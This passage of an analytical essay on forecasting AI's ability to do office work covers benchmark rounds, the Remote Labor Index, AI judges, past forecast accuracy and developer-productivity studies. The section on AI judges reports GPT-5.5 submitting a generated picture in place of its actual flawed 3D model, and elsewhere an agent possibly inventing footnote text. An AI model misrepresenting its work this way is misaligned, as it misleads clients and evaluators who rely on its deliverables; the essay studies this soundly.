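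Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks. An office that has to keep its files on its own computers may therefore have to wait past the completion date, which depends on the best available system.

### The November round

In November, Hong reported on six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

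Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. A forecaster whose pass standard was "as good as a contractor's work" could count that task as completed, but one who required work as good as an employee's could not yet do so.

In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to recheck their drafts might not help.

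General benchmark scores did not predict these results well. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, yet they scored 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. Mantell and Stewart report that in October GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two tied on the office tasks. Someone choosing a model for a trial should therefore try at least two.

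Between the two rounds, about six weeks apart, the score of Anthropic's best Fable model rose 17 points, while that of OpenAI's Astra did not change. These results are a reliable measure of progress only if the tasks and grading stayed the same. A harder task or a stricter rubric could hide progress by both companies, and an easier task could exaggerate it. Comparisons between models in the same round are more reliable. The freelance projects provide separate evidence that Fable 5.2 was a large improvement.

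### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index contains 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Scale AI reported at the launch in October 2025 that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators judge whether a paying client would consider the AI's deliverable at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

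Manus, the best agent at launch, automated six of the 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. These were mostly cheaper projects, which had paid freelancers an average of $287 each, roughly half the average for the whole set. Together the six had paid $1,720, about 1.2% of the total for all 240.

Scale AI sorted the failed submissions by fault:

| Fault | Share of failed submissions |
|---|---|
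| Quality below what a client would accept | 45.6% |
| Incomplete or malformed deliverable | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, unusable or empty files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many submissions had several faults. In one project, the client supplied an image of a ring and wanted the diamond changed to a different cut. The agent ignored the image and generated two new images, which looked amateurish and didn't match each other.

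Newer models have improved quickly:

| Result | Best system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Previous record before mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The Center for AI Safety now gives Fable 5's rate as 15.8%, which matches 38 passes out of 240 projects. The Decoder earlier reported a partial result of 16.1%, so evaluators have presumably since finished the last 22 projects, with about three more passes.

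Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the index's ranking, gives the November figures. Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many projects as the runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 21.3%. GPT-6 Astra completed 20.8% and Fable 5.1 completed 17.9%. Fable 5.2's large lead over its predecessor, on a fixed number of projects with human evaluators, makes its high score at Epoch easier to believe.

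AI still does best at much the same kinds of work as it did at the launch: making sounds and images, writing reports, and finding and organising data. The hardest projects have many files that must be consistent with each other, such as a 3D model of a house that has to look right from every side. Programming projects also often go wrong.

The projects omit much of a normal job. Welingelichte Kringen notes that the index includes no conversations with clients and no assignments that run for months. A 41% rate on these projects is therefore a poor estimate of how much of a research assistant's week AI could take over.

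### How much of the rise is due to better models

The Center for AI Safety also improved the test conditions in mid-2026. Agents now work on a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and they can click and type as well as write commands. They get up to 24 hours per project and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. The budget is $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. Few projects reach the limit, but $150 is three quarters of what the median client paid a human.

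The set-up also includes a critic, a second agent that opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the client's brief. The first agent revises until the critic approves the work or the money runs out. This still counts as a first try under the definition used for office tasks, because no person steps in. But a worker who gives a single prompt to an ordinary chatbot should expect worse results.

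These changes coincided with new models, so the published rates don't show how much each contributed to the rise from 4.2% to 15.8%. The later jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is better evidence that the models improved, assuming both were tested under similar conditions.

The Center for AI Safety says the best rate doubles every three months. This matches the figures so far, but two more doublings would put the rate above 100%. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are better for extending the trend because they have no upper limit. They rose from 0.026 in late October 2025 to 0.70 in November 2026, doubling about every 2.6 months. At that pace, the rate would reach 90%, or odds of 9, after another 3.7 doublings, in about August 2027.

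That date depends heavily on Fable 5.2. If Opus 5.5 is the latest point instead, the odds double every 3.7 months and reach 9 in about May 2028, a shift of nine months. Both dates may be too early if the unfinished projects are much harder than the others.

The time-horizon method does not help here, because the success rate on these projects stays flat or even rises slightly as the work gets longer for people. Agents have to carry out the whole job on these projects, so this result counts against the explanation that success rates fall with length mainly when they must do so. More likely, length does not predict failure here because the projects vary so much in kind. Transcribing music can be quick for a professional and still be beyond AI, while digital art that takes a person hours may take a model minutes. Length may matter more among projects of one kind. For an office task, a forecaster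 should therefore look first at how AI does on similar work and then at how long the task takes.

### AI judges are too generous

Paying people to evaluate 240 projects for every new model is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to open both deliverables and decide whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted the judge's threshold on four older systems until it accepted about 3% of their work, as human evaluators had. They then used it on two newer models.

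| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 projects (6.3%) | 43 projects (17.9%) | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 projects (8.3%) | 45 projects (18.8%) | 2.3 |

The judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, but people had rejected at least 28 of them, even assuming the judge recognised every good deliverable.

The Center for AI Safety thinks this happens because judging the work requires the same skills as doing it. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator instead of a picture of its actual 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look around, and AI agents are still weak at operating such software.

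Dividing the judge's figure by a fixed number won't correct it, because the right divisor was about 1 for the older systems and between 2 and 3 for the newer ones. Nobody can know the divisor for the next model without asking people. If the true rate doubles every three months, a judge that is 2.5 times too generous will report a given low rate about four months before models reach it.

The same team found that its critic agent improved deliverables, so a forecaster can still have an AI look for faults before a person judges the draft.

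### Ho's web page

Making interactive data tools was the task in Epoch's October tests most similar to rebuilding the GATE page. The models' strength in coding is encouraging for the rebuild, but Claude Code had already produced a working page in February. The main problem was that the page's economic model gave the wrong projections.

Ho's task may be easier than Epoch's in one respect, because the agent has a finished page to copy. It can enter the same assumptions into both versions and revise its own until the graphs match. An agent building a new data tool has no finished version to compare against. But the GATE model is numerically unstable, a problem the agent wouldn't face when building an ordinary tool for exploring data.

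Progress on software has been faster than Ho assumed. He started from a time horizon of 6 hours, while Claude Opus 4.6's is about 12, though that measurement is very uncertain. At two doublings a year, starting from 12 hours makes every date six months earlier. Along with Fable 5.2's results, this makes his median of late 2027 look somewhat late. These results don't show that any model could rebuild the page today, since Fable 5.2 met 82% of Epoch's requirements on average but completed none of the tasks to the employee standard.

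### Ho's newsletter article

Epoch's short research reports are the closest match for the article. Models had trouble interpreting results and choosing the key findings in those reports. This is direct evidence against an early date, because Claude made the same kind of mistake when it gave an unsupported explanation of the Cybench scores.

The freelance results look better for AI, where writing reports is among its strongest kinds of work. Part of the difference may be that a client paying a few hundred dollars can be satisfied with a competent report that follows a clear brief, while Ho wanted an article he would publish under his own name in a newsletter with more than ten thousand subscribers.

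Epoch's test was also stricter than Ho's forecast because it allowed no comments, while his two rounds of comments would let an editor point out a missing finding or an unsupported claim. Ho's February trial tested whether the model would then fix such problems without introducing new ones. Epoch's tests allowed only one attempt, so they can't update that result.

Ho's 5% chance by the end of 2026 still looks reasonable. The evidence gives little reason to move his median of late 2028 or early 2029, although models' rapid improvement on freelance work, including reports, makes a date several years later harder to defend.

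### Posting the article

Epoch's five areas don't include publishing, so the best evidence for this task comes from tests of computer use. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task in simulations by OpenAI. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*.

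Computer games offer a second measure. In Epoch's test on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy card game, models have to click the right things on the screen and play for long stretches without help. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. By contrast, Claude got stuck in February because it could not see an open menu.

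Suppose, as a rough guess, that posting to Substack and posting to Epoch's website are each about as hard as a typical OSWorld 2.0 task, and that the 72.6% is the chance of getting such a task completely right. An agent would get both right about 53% of the time (0.726²) and take about 80 minutes, less than Ho's two hours. Ho's condition that the agent might have to work "really slowly" may no longer be needed.

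The true chance could be much lower, because a long article requires the agent to get many small things right. An agent that handles each footnote correctly 97% of the time will get all twenty right only 54% of the time, or 82% of the time if its rate per footnote is 99%. A benchmark of varied computer tasks can't show which of these rates applies to Substack's footnotes, or whether an agent would still make up the text of a note it had failed to read.

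Even so, Ho's 10% probability for the end of 2026 now looks low, and his median of mid-2028 looks late. AI did worst at the posting task in February, but that is now probably the task it will complete first, partly because the website half suits a coding agent.

### What falls due on 31 December

Epoch AI published a 5% probability that a system would succeed at the article by the end of 2026, and 10% for each of the other two tasks. These forecasts can't be scored yet in early December, because a system could still succeed before the deadline. Ho's three median dates can't be settled until much later.

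The greater difficulty is that the question can't be answered by 31 December unless someone runs his exact tasks again. Hong and colleagues mention his three failures in their account of the October tests but report no rerun. Results on other tasks can't replace one, since an agent might still rebuild the GATE page after failing on a different data tool, or fail to post an article despite a good score on OSWorld 2.0.

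Most of the relevant systems are already available. On the lognormal curve through Ho's two points for the web page, about three quarters of his 10% falls before 5 December. The question is therefore largely whether a model available today would succeed, and an afternoon of testing Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would mostly answer it. The trial could take place in January, as long as it used only models and tools available by the end of the year.

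Ho would also have to clarify the wording of his forecasts. An article that he would publish but could have written better would count as a success under his summary table but not under his discussion. For the posting task, he would have to say whether the agent must complete both the Substack and website versions in one run. The phrase "the whole thing" in his table suggests that it must.

Even if the agent failed at posting, Ho could compare its progress with his middling scenario for December, in which the agent transfers most of the footnotes but gets stuck on something trivial. That comparison would show more about his judgement than another "no" on a 10% forecast.

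## How accurate dated forecasts of AI abilities have been

Ho's forecasts are too recent to score, but since at least 2016 researchers have been forecasting when AI will be able to do specific tasks. Enough of the predicted dates have passed to check how accurate such forecasts are.

### Thirty-two tasks dated in 2016

In AI Impacts' first survey, Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers about 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. Each task went to a random subset of at least 24 people. The team repeated the questions with about 740 respondents in 2022 and surveyed 2,778 people about 39 tasks in 2023.

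In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the median dates from the first two surveys with what had happened by 2023. The table lists seven of the tasks.

| Task | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey | First achieved, by Alexander's grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best players at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
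| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | Mid-2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting algorithm | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

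Alexander was amazed by how accurate the 2016 group's forecasts had been. AI completed six tasks before their median forecast dates, and six were completed later or were overdue. Angry Birds was the only task AI still hadn't completed after the date by which respondents had been 90% sure it would.

The split was even partly because he checked in 2023. All six early tasks had a median of 2026, so at that point they could count as early or pending but not as late. Nine other tasks, including assembling any LEGO set and reading a text aloud like a voice actor, had the same median and were not yet due. In total, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years, which suggests that many respondents were picking a round number.

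The most impressive correct forecast, 2023 for the essay, also depends on which respondents one counts. That date comes from the respondents who named years. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast, which also includes those who gave probabilities, was 2026.

Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 forecasts in more detail. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023 and estimated that the experts had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21 (0.19 in another version of his post), a little better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The score would have been 0.27 if the experts had forecast every wait to be 1.5 times longer, and 0.29 if they had forecast every wait to be 1.5 times shorter.

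The experts had the overall pace about right but were much worse at predicting which tasks AI would complete first. Giving each of the 32 tasks the same 28% chance, which adds up to the nine successes they expected, would have scored 0.22, almost the same as their actual forecasts. Levermore got a worse score, 0.31, when he shuffled the dates among the tasks at random. However, he shuffled them only once, and shuffling attaches confident forecasts to the wrong tasks, which equal chances avoid. His method also rounds the experts' probabilities down, which probably made their score slightly worse. He judged that AI had progressed faster than they expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

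### Disputes over what AI had achieved

Levermore gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the number of milestones reached, so the grading is uncertain too. His list of achieved tasks differs from Alexander's only on the essay, which Levermore marked as not done in February 2023.

The two sometimes agree on thin evidence. For example, both accepted that AI could explain its own moves in computer games. One reader of Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* had played part of a chess game in which ChatGPT explained all its moves, before it began making impossible ones. That reader still thought ChatGPT had the skill, but someone who needed correct explanations for a whole game would disagree.

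### Why the 2022 dates were worse

The 2022 respondents did far worse than the 2016 group. By Alexander's count, AI achieved nine tasks earlier than the median forecasts and none on time or late. For eight of the nine, respondents had given less than a 10% chance of success that early.

AI had already done some of these tasks when Grace's team asked about them. An AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median forecast from the 2022 respondents was 2027. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and so thought the question described a harder task than it did.

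That excuse doesn't apply to the five tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed. The median forecasts for those tasks ranged from four to ten years, or 16 to 40 times the actual time. Respondents also predicted the order poorly. Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2, and respondents again expected Angry Birds to come first.

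He suspects that people give a number of years that sounds right for a task of that difficulty, whatever the year is. The surveys were six years apart, so dates would have slipped by six years if everyone had done this, and not at all if everyone had kept to the same dates. The typical date slipped by three years. For the essay, respondents in 2016 correctly forecast seven years, while respondents in 2022 forecast three years for something less than a year away.

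ChatGPT's release reversed the drift toward later dates. Grace and colleagues report that the median dates for the 32 tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. The surveys were 14 months apart, so the typical wait between the survey and the predicted date shrank by a little over two years. The combined forecast for when AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

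Someone who revises a task forecast every year should therefore compare the predicted waits as well as the predicted dates. A forecaster who writes "about two years" in both February 2026 and February 2027 may have a good reason, such as a long-tailed probability distribution, but may also just be repeating a comfortable number.

### One year ahead: the AI Digest survey

The survey that Ho used for his article-writing trial is a cleaner test because most of its questions were about published numbers on a fixed date. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the best scores that AI would reach on five benchmarks by the end of the year.

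| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

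These are good forecasts, and the misses look even smaller when measured in time. If Cybench scores rose evenly through 2025, models passed the forecast score of 62% in late July, about five months early. If OSWorld scores also rose evenly, models passed that forecast in late September, about three months early.

Some respondents answered the survey after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and the best score on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* notes that these respondents generally forecast more progress. Forecasting 40% on FrontierMath was much less impressive after the announcement than before it.

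Even clearly defined questions left some doubt about the results. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which increased the forecast error from about 6 percentage points to 13. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and an untested model might have scored higher.

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the respondents overestimated progress. They reasonably expected high scores because AI companies optimised for it and scores often climb quickly towards the maximum once a model has solved half the problems. Yet the best model reached only about 81%, although models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. The last problems in a set can take longer to solve than a trend suggests, and the last few faults in a deliverable can also take longer to eliminate.

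The forecasts got worse when the questions turned to the world outside benchmarks:

- Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion. The figure was $30.4 billion.
- They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did.
- They gave probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity, for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone by.

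The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an old number for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But revenue grew nearly fivefold, while respondents at the optimistic end assumed it would triple, which would have brought it to only $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure.

Respondents were not typical of the public, or even of AI researchers, as half of them expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030. This half forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. When a person expects very general AI is therefore a poor guide to how well they will forecast next year's scores.

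In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project also graded its own forecasts for 2025. Its forecast for SWE-bench Verified was again too high, while OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast $18 billion. The accuracy of its forecast for METR's 80% time horizon depends on the version used. Actual growth was 1.04 times the pace in its model but 0.66 times the pace in its published graph, which contained an error.

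AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a new edition of the AI Digest survey, which adds questions on how much AI speeds up work. The survey's year-end questions resolve on the same day as Ho's first probability forecasts.

### Are professional forecasters better?

AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked them the same questions as "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of forecasting world events. Most of these superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

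The Institute's 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to a description by Rose Hadshar and the Institute, they worked through four stages over four months, with incentives to be accurate and to write persuasive reasons. The Institute's panel on AI began in June 2025 and had completed three rounds by that autumn, one of them partly about adoption. That round may prove the most useful for forecasts about office work, because most forecasts of AI abilities leave out adoption.

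Forecasters with good general records can still be wrong about AI. Epoch AI cites a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much language models would help with biological work.

Alexander gives figures from Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts on thousands of questions. Its combined forecasts beat Laplace's rule by 1.25 points across 1,373 yes-or-no questions, and by 0.88 points on the 56 questions about AI. Forecasters therefore knew something about AI, but either they knew less about it than about other subjects or the AI questions were harder.

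### A median that lasted seven weeks

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains why she gave up within two months on her forecast for METR's time horizon, which had grown so steadily that it should have been one of the easier quantities to forecast. Cotra had come third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR.

On 14 January 2026, her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours, but she went higher in case the recent acceleration was real.

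Then in February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra wrote that she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. The table shows what different growth rates imply, starting from the February measurement.

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026, starting from 12 hours in early February |
|---|---|
| 183 days (Ho's assumption) | 42 hours |
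| 131 days (models since 2023) | 68 hours |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | About 155 hours |

Even at the slowest rate, the horizon passes her old 80% point. Her new guess requires the horizon to double about every three and a half months.

The revised forecast relied heavily on one very uncertain measurement. Starting from the bottom of METR's confidence interval, about 5 hours, Ho's rate gives only 18 hours by December, and the January forecast would have needed no change. Cotra knew this and did not take the 12 hours literally. She also looked at the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four of them reliably, which makes it hard to believe that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks ten months later.

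Both of her figures are hard to score because METR regards measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable. She expected her colleagues to struggle to build new tasks of the same kind that were long enough. A forecast can be impossible to score if it uses a measure that is already close to its upper limit.

### How the longer forecasts moved in 2026

In the spring, the AI Futures Project also moved its dates earlier, after agentic coding had progressed faster over three to five months than its forecasters expected. The dates are for when an "automated coder" will exist, meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

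Two of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, use the same model with different settings. In the comments on the update, the AI Futures Project swaps Kokotajlo's settings for Lifland's one at a time:

| Settings | Date for the automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | June 2028 |
| With Lifland's doubling time, 4.5 months instead of 4 | October 2028 |
| With Lifland's required 80% horizon as well, 125 years of work instead of 1 | December 2029 |
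| All of Lifland's | November 2029 |

Disagreement about how fast AI is improving accounts for four months of the gap between the forecasts, and disagreement about how good it must be to do the job accounts for 14 months. So forecasters can nearly agree about the pace of progress and still give dates more than a year apart.

One reader objected that no company will ever face the choice the definition describes, so even Kokotajlo and Lifland might be unable to agree that the definition had been met. The person who replied accepted this weakness and asked for a better definition.

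Forecasters also tend to revise their dates in the same direction around the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor* tracked well-known forecasters who had published at least two dates. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, several moved them later and only one moved earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. Forecasters who can guess which way their next revision will go should make it now, and FutureSearch's writer admits to feeling able to guess.

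### Judging AI's help with one's own work

Forecasting when AI will complete an office task starts with judging how useful AI is today, and people can misjudge that. In a trial between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

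The AI tools in that trial are long out of date. METR (2026) tried to update the result with a second experiment from August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the 10 developers who had taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

METR doesn't trust these estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also hurt recruitment. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, but it can't say by how much.

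In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, who typically reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR doubts that the effect is so large, partly because of the earlier trial and partly because people change which tasks they do when a tool makes some of them faster. Someone who makes 20 charts with AI in an afternoon might have made only two by hand, so the time saved on 20 charts greatly overstates the AI's value. Counting output has the same problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. From this, Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that individual researchers became more than twice as productive, which is still far less than eightfold.

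The developers misjudged the speed of their own work, on projects they knew well, within hours of doing it. Someone who forecasts from a general impression that AI "nearly" does a task could misjudge its current ability by a similar margin. Timing the prompting, checking and repair, as in the failure record, takes little effort and helps guard against this.

### Do errors about benchmarks carry over to usable work?

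One-year forecasts of benchmark scores were off by a few months. Survey forecasts of single demonstrations, such as AI writing an essay or winning at poker, were often years too early or too late. Part of this difference is probably because the survey forecasts covered longer periods, from three years to several decades. Forecasts of when AI will do work that somebody would use are rare, and few have reached their predicted dates.

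Two tasks in the 2016 survey resemble ordinary jobs: phone banking without annoying customers more than human operators do, and translating most kinds of text about as well as an untrained bilingual person. The median forecasts were 2022 and 2023, but both graders thought AI could not yet do either task in 2023. AI had been writing simple code since 2021, though experts had not expected that until 2026. These results would fit the idea that AI demonstrations arrive earlier than forecast and dependable service later, but two tasks are weak evidence, and the laundry and Angry Birds tasks were also late.

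People who underestimated progress on benchmarks have some reason to expect AI to do usable work sooner than they had forecast. The same models do both, so a mistake about the general pace of progress affects both forecasts. Revenue also supports this. Customers paid almost twice as much for AI in 2025 as a group of unusually optimistic forecasters expected, and they presumably found some use for it.

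However, benchmark scores can rise without the work becoming usable. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests. Epoch AI largely agrees with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models have become impressive at the pace optimists predicted but useful only at the pace sceptics predicted, though it says revenue may be an exception. In the 2016 survey, forecasts for text and for robots erred in opposite directions, so forecasters who are too cautious about one kind of ability aren't necessarily too cautious about another.

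The disagreement depends on whether the gap between passing a test and doing usable work stays the same size. Ho in effect allowed for this gap by treating the GATE web page task as two to three times longer than he had estimated. At his rate of two doublings a year, that allowance adds 6 to 10 months to the date. If horizons double every 131 days, it adds 4 to 7 months, so a forecaster who has underestimated the pace should both move the trend date earlier and shorten the allowance. If the gap is widening, as Naam argues from OpenAI's figures for 80% success, the allowance has to grow. A surprising benchmark score is then a reason to run the task again before changing its date.
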